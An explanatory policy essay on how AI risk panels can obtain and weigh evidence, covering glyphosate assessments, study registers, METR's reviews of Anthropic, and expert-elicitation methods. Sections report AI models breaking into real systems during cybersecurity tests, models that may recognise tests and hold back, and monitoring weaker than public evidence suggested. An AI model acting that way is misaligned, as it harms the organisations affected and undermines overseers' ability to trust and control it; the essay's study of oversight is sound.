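Members may start work on their own initiative, but only an appointed rapporteur can ask for documents, and under the regulation the Commission "may" appoint one. If it doesn't, members who suspect a problem have no one who can request documents about it.

The limit on who sees the material is a bigger problem. An alert needs 31 votes, so even if the rapporteur and both contributors vote for it, at least 28 votes must come from colleagues who have not read the company's documents. The regulation does not specify how much the three may tell them. A written summary would help, provided the company could remove secrets from it but not change its conclusions.

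The AI Office must regularly report the panel's requests, and its decisions on them, to the AI Board. This is a useful safeguard against obstruction by the Office, because member states would notice repeated refusals.

There are good reasons to protect trade secrets. A description of how a company trained its model could save a competitor months of work, and panel members are free to join a competitor when they leave. Engineers who expect leaks may also write less down, leaving the panel less to request. Some files describe working cyberattacks and would be dangerous if published. But a company also has an incentive to call an embarrassing test result a secret, even though a rival could seldom profit from knowing that a model had failed a safety test. Food regulators have argued for years, most fiercely over a weedkiller, about where to draw this line.

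### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Environmental groups blamed the disagreement on EFSA's use of secret industry studies, while the industry said IARC had answered a different question. Both explanations are partly right.

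IARC considers only publicly available evidence. EFSA started from a draft by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which had worked from the manufacturers' application and its many unpublished studies. In a 2019 study for members of the European Parliament, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher reported that the institute had copied from that application about half of its chapters on published health studies. The institute replied that assessors normally reuse passages they agree with.

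The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached much the same conclusion as EFSA. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the evidence on genetic damage that the EPA and IARC had used, and his figures are the best available on how much a study's origin mattered. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which found some. Benbrook had been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, Roundup's maker, but anyone can check his count. The count does not show that the companies' studies were wrong, because journals tend to favour positive results and the peer-reviewed studies more often tested finished weedkillers, whose other ingredients may do damage of their own. EFSA's conclusion covered only glyphosate itself.

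The industry's explanation relies on the difference between a hazard and a risk. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. It puts processed meat in the same category as plutonium because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally strong, though the dangers are very different. This distinction explains well why a third assessment, by an expert group of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency in 2016, found glyphosate unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet. It explains EFSA's conclusion less well, because EFSA also judged hazard.

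Differences in exposure matter for the same reason. IARC's human evidence came largely from people who had worked with pesticides and could absorb far more than someone eating treated wheat. EFSA estimated exposure from food and from approved uses, and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult. These figures help in judging whether bread is safe, but they cannot show whether glyphosate can cause cancer.

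The agencies also disagreed about studies that both had seen. In some mouse experiments, IARC's experts found that tumours became more common as the dose rose. The German assessors also found such trends when they recalculated, but attributed them to chance or to extremely high doses. Christopher Portier and more than 90 colleagues criticised that interpretation in 2016. Portier had advised IARC's group and also worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, so there were interested parties on both sides of the dispute.

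Nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from the unpublished studies, but full disclosure in 2015 would probably have narrowed it without ending it. The clearer harm was that outsiders could not check EFSA's reasoning. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament had to sue for access. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusals to release the studies, ruling that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests.

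Published research may also lack independence. In 2000 three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review that found Roundup posed no health risk to humans. A Monsanto email that later came out in court cases suggested that company staff had written the review and the outside scientists had edited and signed it. The journal's editor retracted it in late 2025, citing doubts about who had written it, possible undisclosed payments, and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. Monsanto maintained that the article had properly acknowledged its role. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who had asked for the retraction, found that the review was among the most cited papers on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, so for 25 years readers had taken it for an outside opinion. The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer.

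### A register of industry studies

In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate. It also asked that regulators rely only on published studies that public authorities had commissioned. The EU still lets manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, but its Transparency Regulation, adopted in 2019 and applied since March 2021, makes it harder for them to hide a result.

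A company must now notify EFSA of each study it commissions for an EU application, including the study's scope, the laboratory and the planned dates. Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA too, so staff can compare the two lists. If the company later leaves out a study it notified EFSA of, or submits one it didn't, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason. After supplying what was missing, the company must wait six months before EFSA checks the application again.

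EFSA publishes the studies early in the assessment and asks the public whether other relevant data exist. If the company shows that disclosure could cause significant harm, it can keep certain kinds of information confidential, such as its manufacturing process, but not EFSA's conclusions about foreseeable health effects.

In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies of pesticides' effects on brain development that companies had given to American regulators, and found that the companies had not given nine of them to EU regulators. The nine studies were older than the register, but it might have missed some of them anyway, because it covers only studies that companies commission for EU applications.

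Nobody appears to have shown yet that the regulation has changed EFSA's conclusions. Glyphosate's 2023 renewal doesn't test this, because the manufacturers filed their studies before the register opened. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register trials and their main outcomes in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things, such as the quality of standard care, also changed over those years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

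An AI register could cover the tests that a company will use to decide whether to release a model, and every evaluation the company commissions from outsiders. It could not list every test, since a company may run thousands of automated ones in a day. Regulators would also need a different penalty, such as fines, because AI companies do not submit applications that regulators could declare invalid.

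### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the Californian evaluator, provides the clearest example of what private access adds. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

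In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and had no wider access to Anthropic's systems for the review. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

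The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and after reading them the reviewers concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So an expert with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. This is a single case, but the effect on readers resembles the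 one Turner found with antidepressants.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because it had tested the model itself, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

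Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's access widened considerably in mid-October. The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they now thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

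METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. Readers could therefore check much less of this work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Every AI panel should attach a similar statement to its findings, because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust without revealing company secrets.

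Preparing evidence for an outsider can also help a company find problems it had overlooked. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while staff were gathering material for METR, they found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

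Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. The second objection is more serious, because METR's reviews have been critical enough to show that it will publish unwelcome findings, but no evaluator can investigate a company that has stopped giving it access. The EU panel's access to evidence is slower and narrower, but a company cannot legally withdraw it.

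### OpenAI's dismissals and the people who supply evidence

Documents are seldom clear on their own, so outside assessors also depend on employees who know where to look and what the files mean. Those employees can lose their jobs. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

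OpenAI and the three safety team members it fired give different reasons for the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and the IT department had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and warned that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

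OpenAI says an investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

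Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot publish because of employment law or confidentiality, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. The case is therefore weak evidence that the company punished people for informing METR, but it is better evidence of how vulnerable such people are. Colleagues who watched METR's main technical contact leave under escort, without a public explanation, may well say less to the next evaluator, even if the dismissal was justified.

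The law only partly protects employees who share information with outside assessors. Since January 2026, California has protected certain AI employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, or to managers able to deal with them. METR is a private organisation, so the law probably does not cover what employees tell it. A panel could reduce the risk to these employees by agreeing in writing with each company what its contacts may discuss, and by having more than one contact there. If a company removed a contact, it should have to tell the panel why, in confidence if necessary.

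### Whose evidence the UN Panel used

The UN Panel cannot demand documents, so it works from what others have published. Tucker and colleagues criticise its preliminary report as inconsistent because it warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. They cite the report's benchmark scores and its estimate of how fast AI agents are improving as examples.

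They have a point about the benchmarks. The panel's chart of rising scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that runs some tests itself and also collects results from developers. Developers' results can be very different from independent ones. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the chart. When Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest. OpenAI had also paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The UN chart doesn't include any of this information.

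The criticism is weaker for the second example. The report cites a finding that the length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR, which publishes the best-known estimates of this trend, runs its own tests and is not paid for them, although it needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. The critics' term "developer-adjacent" is fair, but it covers a wide range of relationships.

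Without evidence that came from companies or depended on their cooperation, the panel could have written very little about the newest models. The United Nations report acknowledges that models may have memorised published answers, may recognise tests and may hold back during them, but it does not indicate which figures each problem affects.

Labelling industry sources would have been easy. The first International AI Safety Report put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company, and beside preprints with at least half their authors working for AI companies. Readers could easily see where a paragraph relied on industry sources.

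### Grading evidence by its origin

An asterisk can show readers where evidence came from, but not how much to trust it. Toxicologists have long graded studies on a scale that Hans-Josef Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF proposed in 1997. It gives the highest grade to studies that follow official test guidelines and strict laboratory record-keeping. Companies pay to meet these standards because regulators require it, but university scientists seldom do, so the scale tends to rank industry studies above academic ones. It mostly measures how well a laboratory documented its work, so a study can score highly even if its research question was chosen to suit the company.

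Ordinary checks of a study's methods may not catch bias linked to its sponsor. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane and found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Differences in the usual measures of quality did not explain the gap. A panel therefore has reason to record a study's origin separately from its judgement of the methods.

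For AI, a panel needs to know which organisation wrote a document, who chose the material, and whether the company could hold anything back. The evidence in this section differs on all three points.

| Evidence | Who did the work | What they could use | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic | Its own records | Complete |
| METR's October review | METR | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact, did neither |
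| METR's November assessment | METR | Extensive internal data | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| Epoch AI's test of o3 | Epoch AI | The released model | None |

No row is best for every purpose. Epoch AI's result is the easiest to repeat, but a test of a released model gives little evidence about what a company is building internally. METR's November assessment covers that internal work, but readers can verify very little of it. A panel that wants to rely on such an assessment could ask a second group with the same access to try to replicate its conclusion.

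Companies can supply some of the missing detail. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made the evaluators more confident that their test results were not misleading. A checklist still relies on the company's word, but it commits the company to specific statements that a regulator can later compare with the documents.

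Courts give extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them, and a panel can do the same with companies' claims. When Anthropic reports that its models broke into other organisations' computers, it has little reason to invent the story, though it may still understate how serious the break-ins were. A report that its monitoring works is in its interest, so a panel should ask to see cases where the monitoring failed. Benchmark scores are harder to judge this way because a high score can make a model look dangerous but also helps to sell it. A panel that uses developers' scores to warn about rapid progress may be repeating marketing, so it should give an independent result beside each score or state that none exists.

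## Combining expert judgements and stating uncertainty

Panel members can read the same evidence and disagree about what it shows, so the panel has to combine their opinions into one statement that readers can understand. METR's reviewers judged in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low. One reader might take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in a million. A regulator could reasonably restrict a model at the first figure and leave it unrestricted at the second.

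### How the IPCC and EFSA label uncertainty

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two scales, one of which expresses confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should raise the level, but no formula determines it, so two teams could assign different levels to the same finding. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and don't assign a level of confidence.

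The other scale expresses the likelihood of an outcome in percentage bands. Authors use it when they can put a number on their uncertainty, whether from statistics, models or their own judgement, and they should normally have high confidence in that number. Confidence is separate from probability, so someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%.

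Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to explain in the text how they reached each rating. *Confident, likely, or both*, a later study of IPCC reports, notes that critics found the scales unclear and inconsistently used, but that the IPCC had not updated them since 2010.

EFSA goes further in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty, asking panels to give a probability wherever they can. A panel first defines its question precisely enough that someone could, in principle, check the answer. It then lists what it is unsure about, such as a shortage of studies or extrapolating from rats to people, and estimates the combined effect on its conclusion. It must also name any uncertainty that the probability leaves out. In its opinions on imported plants, for example, EFSA estimates how many plants in every 10,000 would be free of a particular pest and states how sure the experts are of that number.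 If members cannot give any probability, they should say so plainly.

| IPCC term | Probability | EFSA term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
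| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |

EFSA borrowed most of the IPCC's terms but removed the overlaps between them. Authors using the IPCC's scale can call an outcome with a 99.5% chance "likely", though they would normally choose a stronger word. Authors using EFSA's scale must call it "almost certain". EFSA's version is better for an AI panel, because "unlikely" should not cover both a 30% and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

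### What readers take the words to mean

People can misread a word even when it has been defined. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70% in a sentence about past temperatures, although the IPCC defines it as more than 90%.

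Letting some volunteers open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they wanted helped surprisingly little. Only 6% of them gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%, compared with 3% of those who had no table. Showing other volunteers the numbers beside the word in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", worked better. The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's bands dropped from 53% to 41%.

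Budescu's team later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. His university, Fordham, reported that the vast majority of readers put "very likely" at around 70%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that adding numbers raised the share of estimates within the IPCC's band from about 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely".

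The remedy roughly doubled correct readings of the extreme terms, but most people still answered outside the range they were shown. Some may have read carelessly, and others may have reported their own opinion of the climate. The participants were members of the public, and officials who work with such reports may do better. Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage, and letting authors narrow a range when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)". Both changes would be easier for a new panel than for the IPCC, which must stay consistent with decades of reports.

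The wording of a small probability can also affect whether readers think experts agree. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, people took both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 20%, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". In another, people inferred more scientific agreement from a range of 10–33% than from "unlikely". This matters for AI because the gravest risks that panels discuss may be improbable. If a panel unanimously calls a catastrophe "unlikely", readers could think that its members are divided or that they have dismissed the danger.

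### Collecting opinions before the group settles on one

Choosing the right word is useful only if the judgement behind it is sound. In an ordinary meeting, a senior member may speak first and others may adjust their views to match. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before any discussion. Expert elicitation turns this advice into a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them.

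Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the oldest such procedure, Delphi, in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for unusual ones but without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. After two or more rounds, the organiser usually takes the median. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds without embarrassment, and a famous professor's estimate carries no more weight than a junior colleague's.

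In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of experiments, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of people's separate judgements in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are only moderate evidence of how well Delphi works with specialists. Delphi can also produce agreement simply because people dislike standing out and move their answers towards the middle.

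The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Melbourne developed, adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, and says how likely the truth is to fall between the lowest and highest.
2. The experts see one another's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator. They compare evidence and check that they have understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree.
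3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA with 76 participants, who predicted 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. The combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved both. This was one study of one subject, but the procedure is cheap and works remotely, so it would suit the UN Panel, whose 40 members live all over the world. Discussion would be particularly valuable on AI questions, since two members who disagree about "loss of control" may be imagining different events.

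### Why averaging best guesses goes wrong

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows that averaging experts' best guesses, as many people would, can work badly. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their median guesses was 533, and the true number was 200. When the researchers instead averaged the experts' whole probability distributions, the median of the result was quite close to 200.

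Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is worse still. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. The averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which looks precise, but each expert is at least 90% sure that the quantity lies outside it. Averaging the two distributions keeps about half the probability near each expert's range, which describes the group's opinion much better. An AI panel could easily face this situation if some members expected very fast progress and others a plateau.

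Across 49 studies, averaging experts' best guesses typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their full distributions with equal weights. A panel can therefore improve its estimates considerably by asking members for ranges, even if it weights all members equally.

### Cooke's classical model, step by step

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, thinks they do. In the method he calls the classical model, each expert's weight depends on how well they answer test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them when they respond. The salmonella question was one of these test questions.

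For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall in the first interval, 45% in the second, 45% in the third and 5% in the fourth.

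The organiser compares these expected shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s. The comparison uses this formula, in which N is the number of questions, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the four intervals:

r = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions by giving a range. One true answer falls below Expert A's range and one falls above it. For Expert B, three fall below and three above.

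| Interval | Expected share | Expert A's share | A's s ln(s/p) | Expert B's share | B's s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.047 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.751 |

Multiplying each sum by 2N, which is 20, gives r = 0.89 for Expert A and 15.0 for Expert B. The organiser then looks up r in the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to get the calibration score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Expert A scores about 0.83. Expert B scores about 0.002, because six of their ten answers fell outside ranges meant to hold nine, which would hardly ever happen to a well-calibrated person.

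An expert could avoid such failures by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards informativeness. It measures how much narrower an expert's distribution is than a flat one, which treats every value as equally likely. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give an information score of about 0.55. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, which span half that range, give a score of about 1.15.

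An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score. If Expert A typically gave wider ranges than Expert B, A's weight would be 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46, and B's would be 0.002 × 1.15, or about 0.002. Expert A would have more than 99% of the total weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate so that experts could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

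Finally, the organiser sets a calibration cut-off and gives no weight to experts who fall below it. The cut-off ensures that experts can maximise their expected long-run score only by stating what they truly believe. The organiser then takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions for the questions that nobody can yet answer.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The organiser can fix it at a conventional value such as 0.05, set it low enough to include every expert, or choose the value that gives the combined estimate the best score. The last option often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports a study of how an Asian carp invasion would affect Lake Erie, in which one of the 11 experts received all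 the weight, although eight of the others had scored above 0.05. An international panel could not easily justify to governments a finding on AI that rested on one member's opinion, so it should fix the cut-off in advance or include everyone.

Ten questions are also rather few. An expert whose ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score about 0.55, well below Expert A, who missed two. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can separate experts only when they differ greatly. Such differences are common, though. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

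### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Organisers can rarely check the forecasts that matter, because the events may be decades away or never happen. Researchers therefore use some of the test questions to set each expert's weight and the rest to check how accurate the combined judgement is. With ten questions, they can use eight to set the weights and the other two to check the result, and repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the pair.

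Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42. They also randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that the actual differences between experts were too large to be due to chance.

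But the combined score multiplies calibration by informativeness, and performance weighting's advantage came entirely from informativeness. On questions not used to set the weights, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both did well, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weighting gave narrower ranges but was slightly less reliable.

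Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found they did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests, which removed one question at a time, were biased against performance weights. That may be right, but Cooke invented the method and has co-written much of the research in its favour, so independent researchers should repeat the recent tests.

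The method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For most questions, an AI panel would lose little by weighting members equally, provided it first collected their full ranges in private. Performance weights are more useful when a decision depends on a narrow range, or when a few overconfident members might distort the result.

### Ice sheets: a case where models were not enough

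In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, used the classical model to estimate how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea levels. Computer models represented some of the important processes badly, so more runs of the same models would not have answered the question.

Cooke lists 20 experts and 16 test questions for the study. The performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.94 on those questions, compared with 0.13 for equal weights, and gave narrower ranges. These scores overstate the method's performance because the same questions were also used to set the weights.

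For a world 5°C warmer, the experts' combined median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea levels by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. Total sea-level rise, including other causes, could exceed two metres. The IPCC used the study in its 2021 report but kept it separate from the main projections. The report gave a likely range of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, but noted that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, a statement it assigned low confidence.

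An AI panel could copy this arrangement. A coastal engineer who can tolerate occasional flooding may plan for the likely range, but someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station also needs to know about unlikely, extreme outcomes. If the IPCC had waited for models it had confidence in, it could have told the person choosing the site very little.

### Finding test questions for AI

Glaciologists could test themselves on recent measurements of ice, but the corresponding questions about AI catastrophes have no answers yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies this as a basic difficulty. Analysts can check a flood model against records of floods, but they cannot check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and the model is meant to help prevent the events that would test it.

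Panels could still write useful questions about smaller matters. Before Anthropic disclosed how often its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, an organiser could have asked panel members to estimate the number of cases. The company's first search missed one case, so the answers used for scoring may also need correcting. The AI Office could also ask EU panel members to predict confidential test results it already holds, or the outcomes of trials that measure how much a model helps novices.

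The weakness of this approach is that someone who predicts next month's test scores accurately may have no special insight into whether AI systems will escape human control. But if a member is very overconfident about next month's scores, there is reason to doubt their precise estimate for 2035. Test questions would therefore be more useful for identifying members who judge uncertainty badly than for finding the one who best judges the risk of catastrophe. Organisers would also have to replace the questions often, because knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly.

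Finding suitable experts is difficult too. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both a field such as biological weapons and the way AI changes it. Generalists with strong forecasting records might help, though it is unclear how well they would judge a technical step in a cyberattack. Some researchers use language models to simulate experts, which costs little, and some of the resulting estimates correlate closely with human ones. However, the models are then estimating the danger of their own technology, and a model that can recognise when it is being tested might do so here.

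### Recent estimates of AI risk

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a survey on how AI could change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. It questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to about 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

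These numbers are much more useful than a statement that AI "increases biological risk". At a constant rate, 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%. A regulator can compare that difference with the cost of the safeguards. The estimates depend on an observable condition, so readers can tell when the higher figure applies. A model had already passed the test by the time the study appeared, though most of the experts had not expected this before 2030. The figures are still opinions about an event with few precedents, and the medians don't show how much the experts disagreed.

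Another approach divides a disaster into steps. In 2025 work described by Jackson and colleagues, Murray, Barrett and others modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks this way. Human and simulated experts estimated how a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

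This method shows each step of the argument, so a critic can dispute one and recalculate the result. However, the result can be misleading if analysts wrongly treat the steps as independent. If an attack needs three steps to succeed and each has a 50% chance, the overall chance is 12.5% if the steps are independent, but 50% if one underlying ability decides all three. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence, although AI abilities tend to improve together. Analysts also model only the scenarios they have thought of, so their total risk estimates may be too low.

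The wording of the question also matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Others were asked only about cases where humans had failed to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but a panel should treat such numbers as rough. IDEA's discussion stage, where experts compare their interpretations of the question, might catch some of these problems.

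### "May", "could" and "plausible" in the AI reports

The two published assessments of AI mostly use ordinary words to describe uncertainty in their summaries. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 it is "plausible" that progress could slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. They used OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to make these outcomes more specific, but the passage does not give a probability for any of them. A minister might prepare differently for a 5% chance of dramatic acceleration than for a 50% chance.

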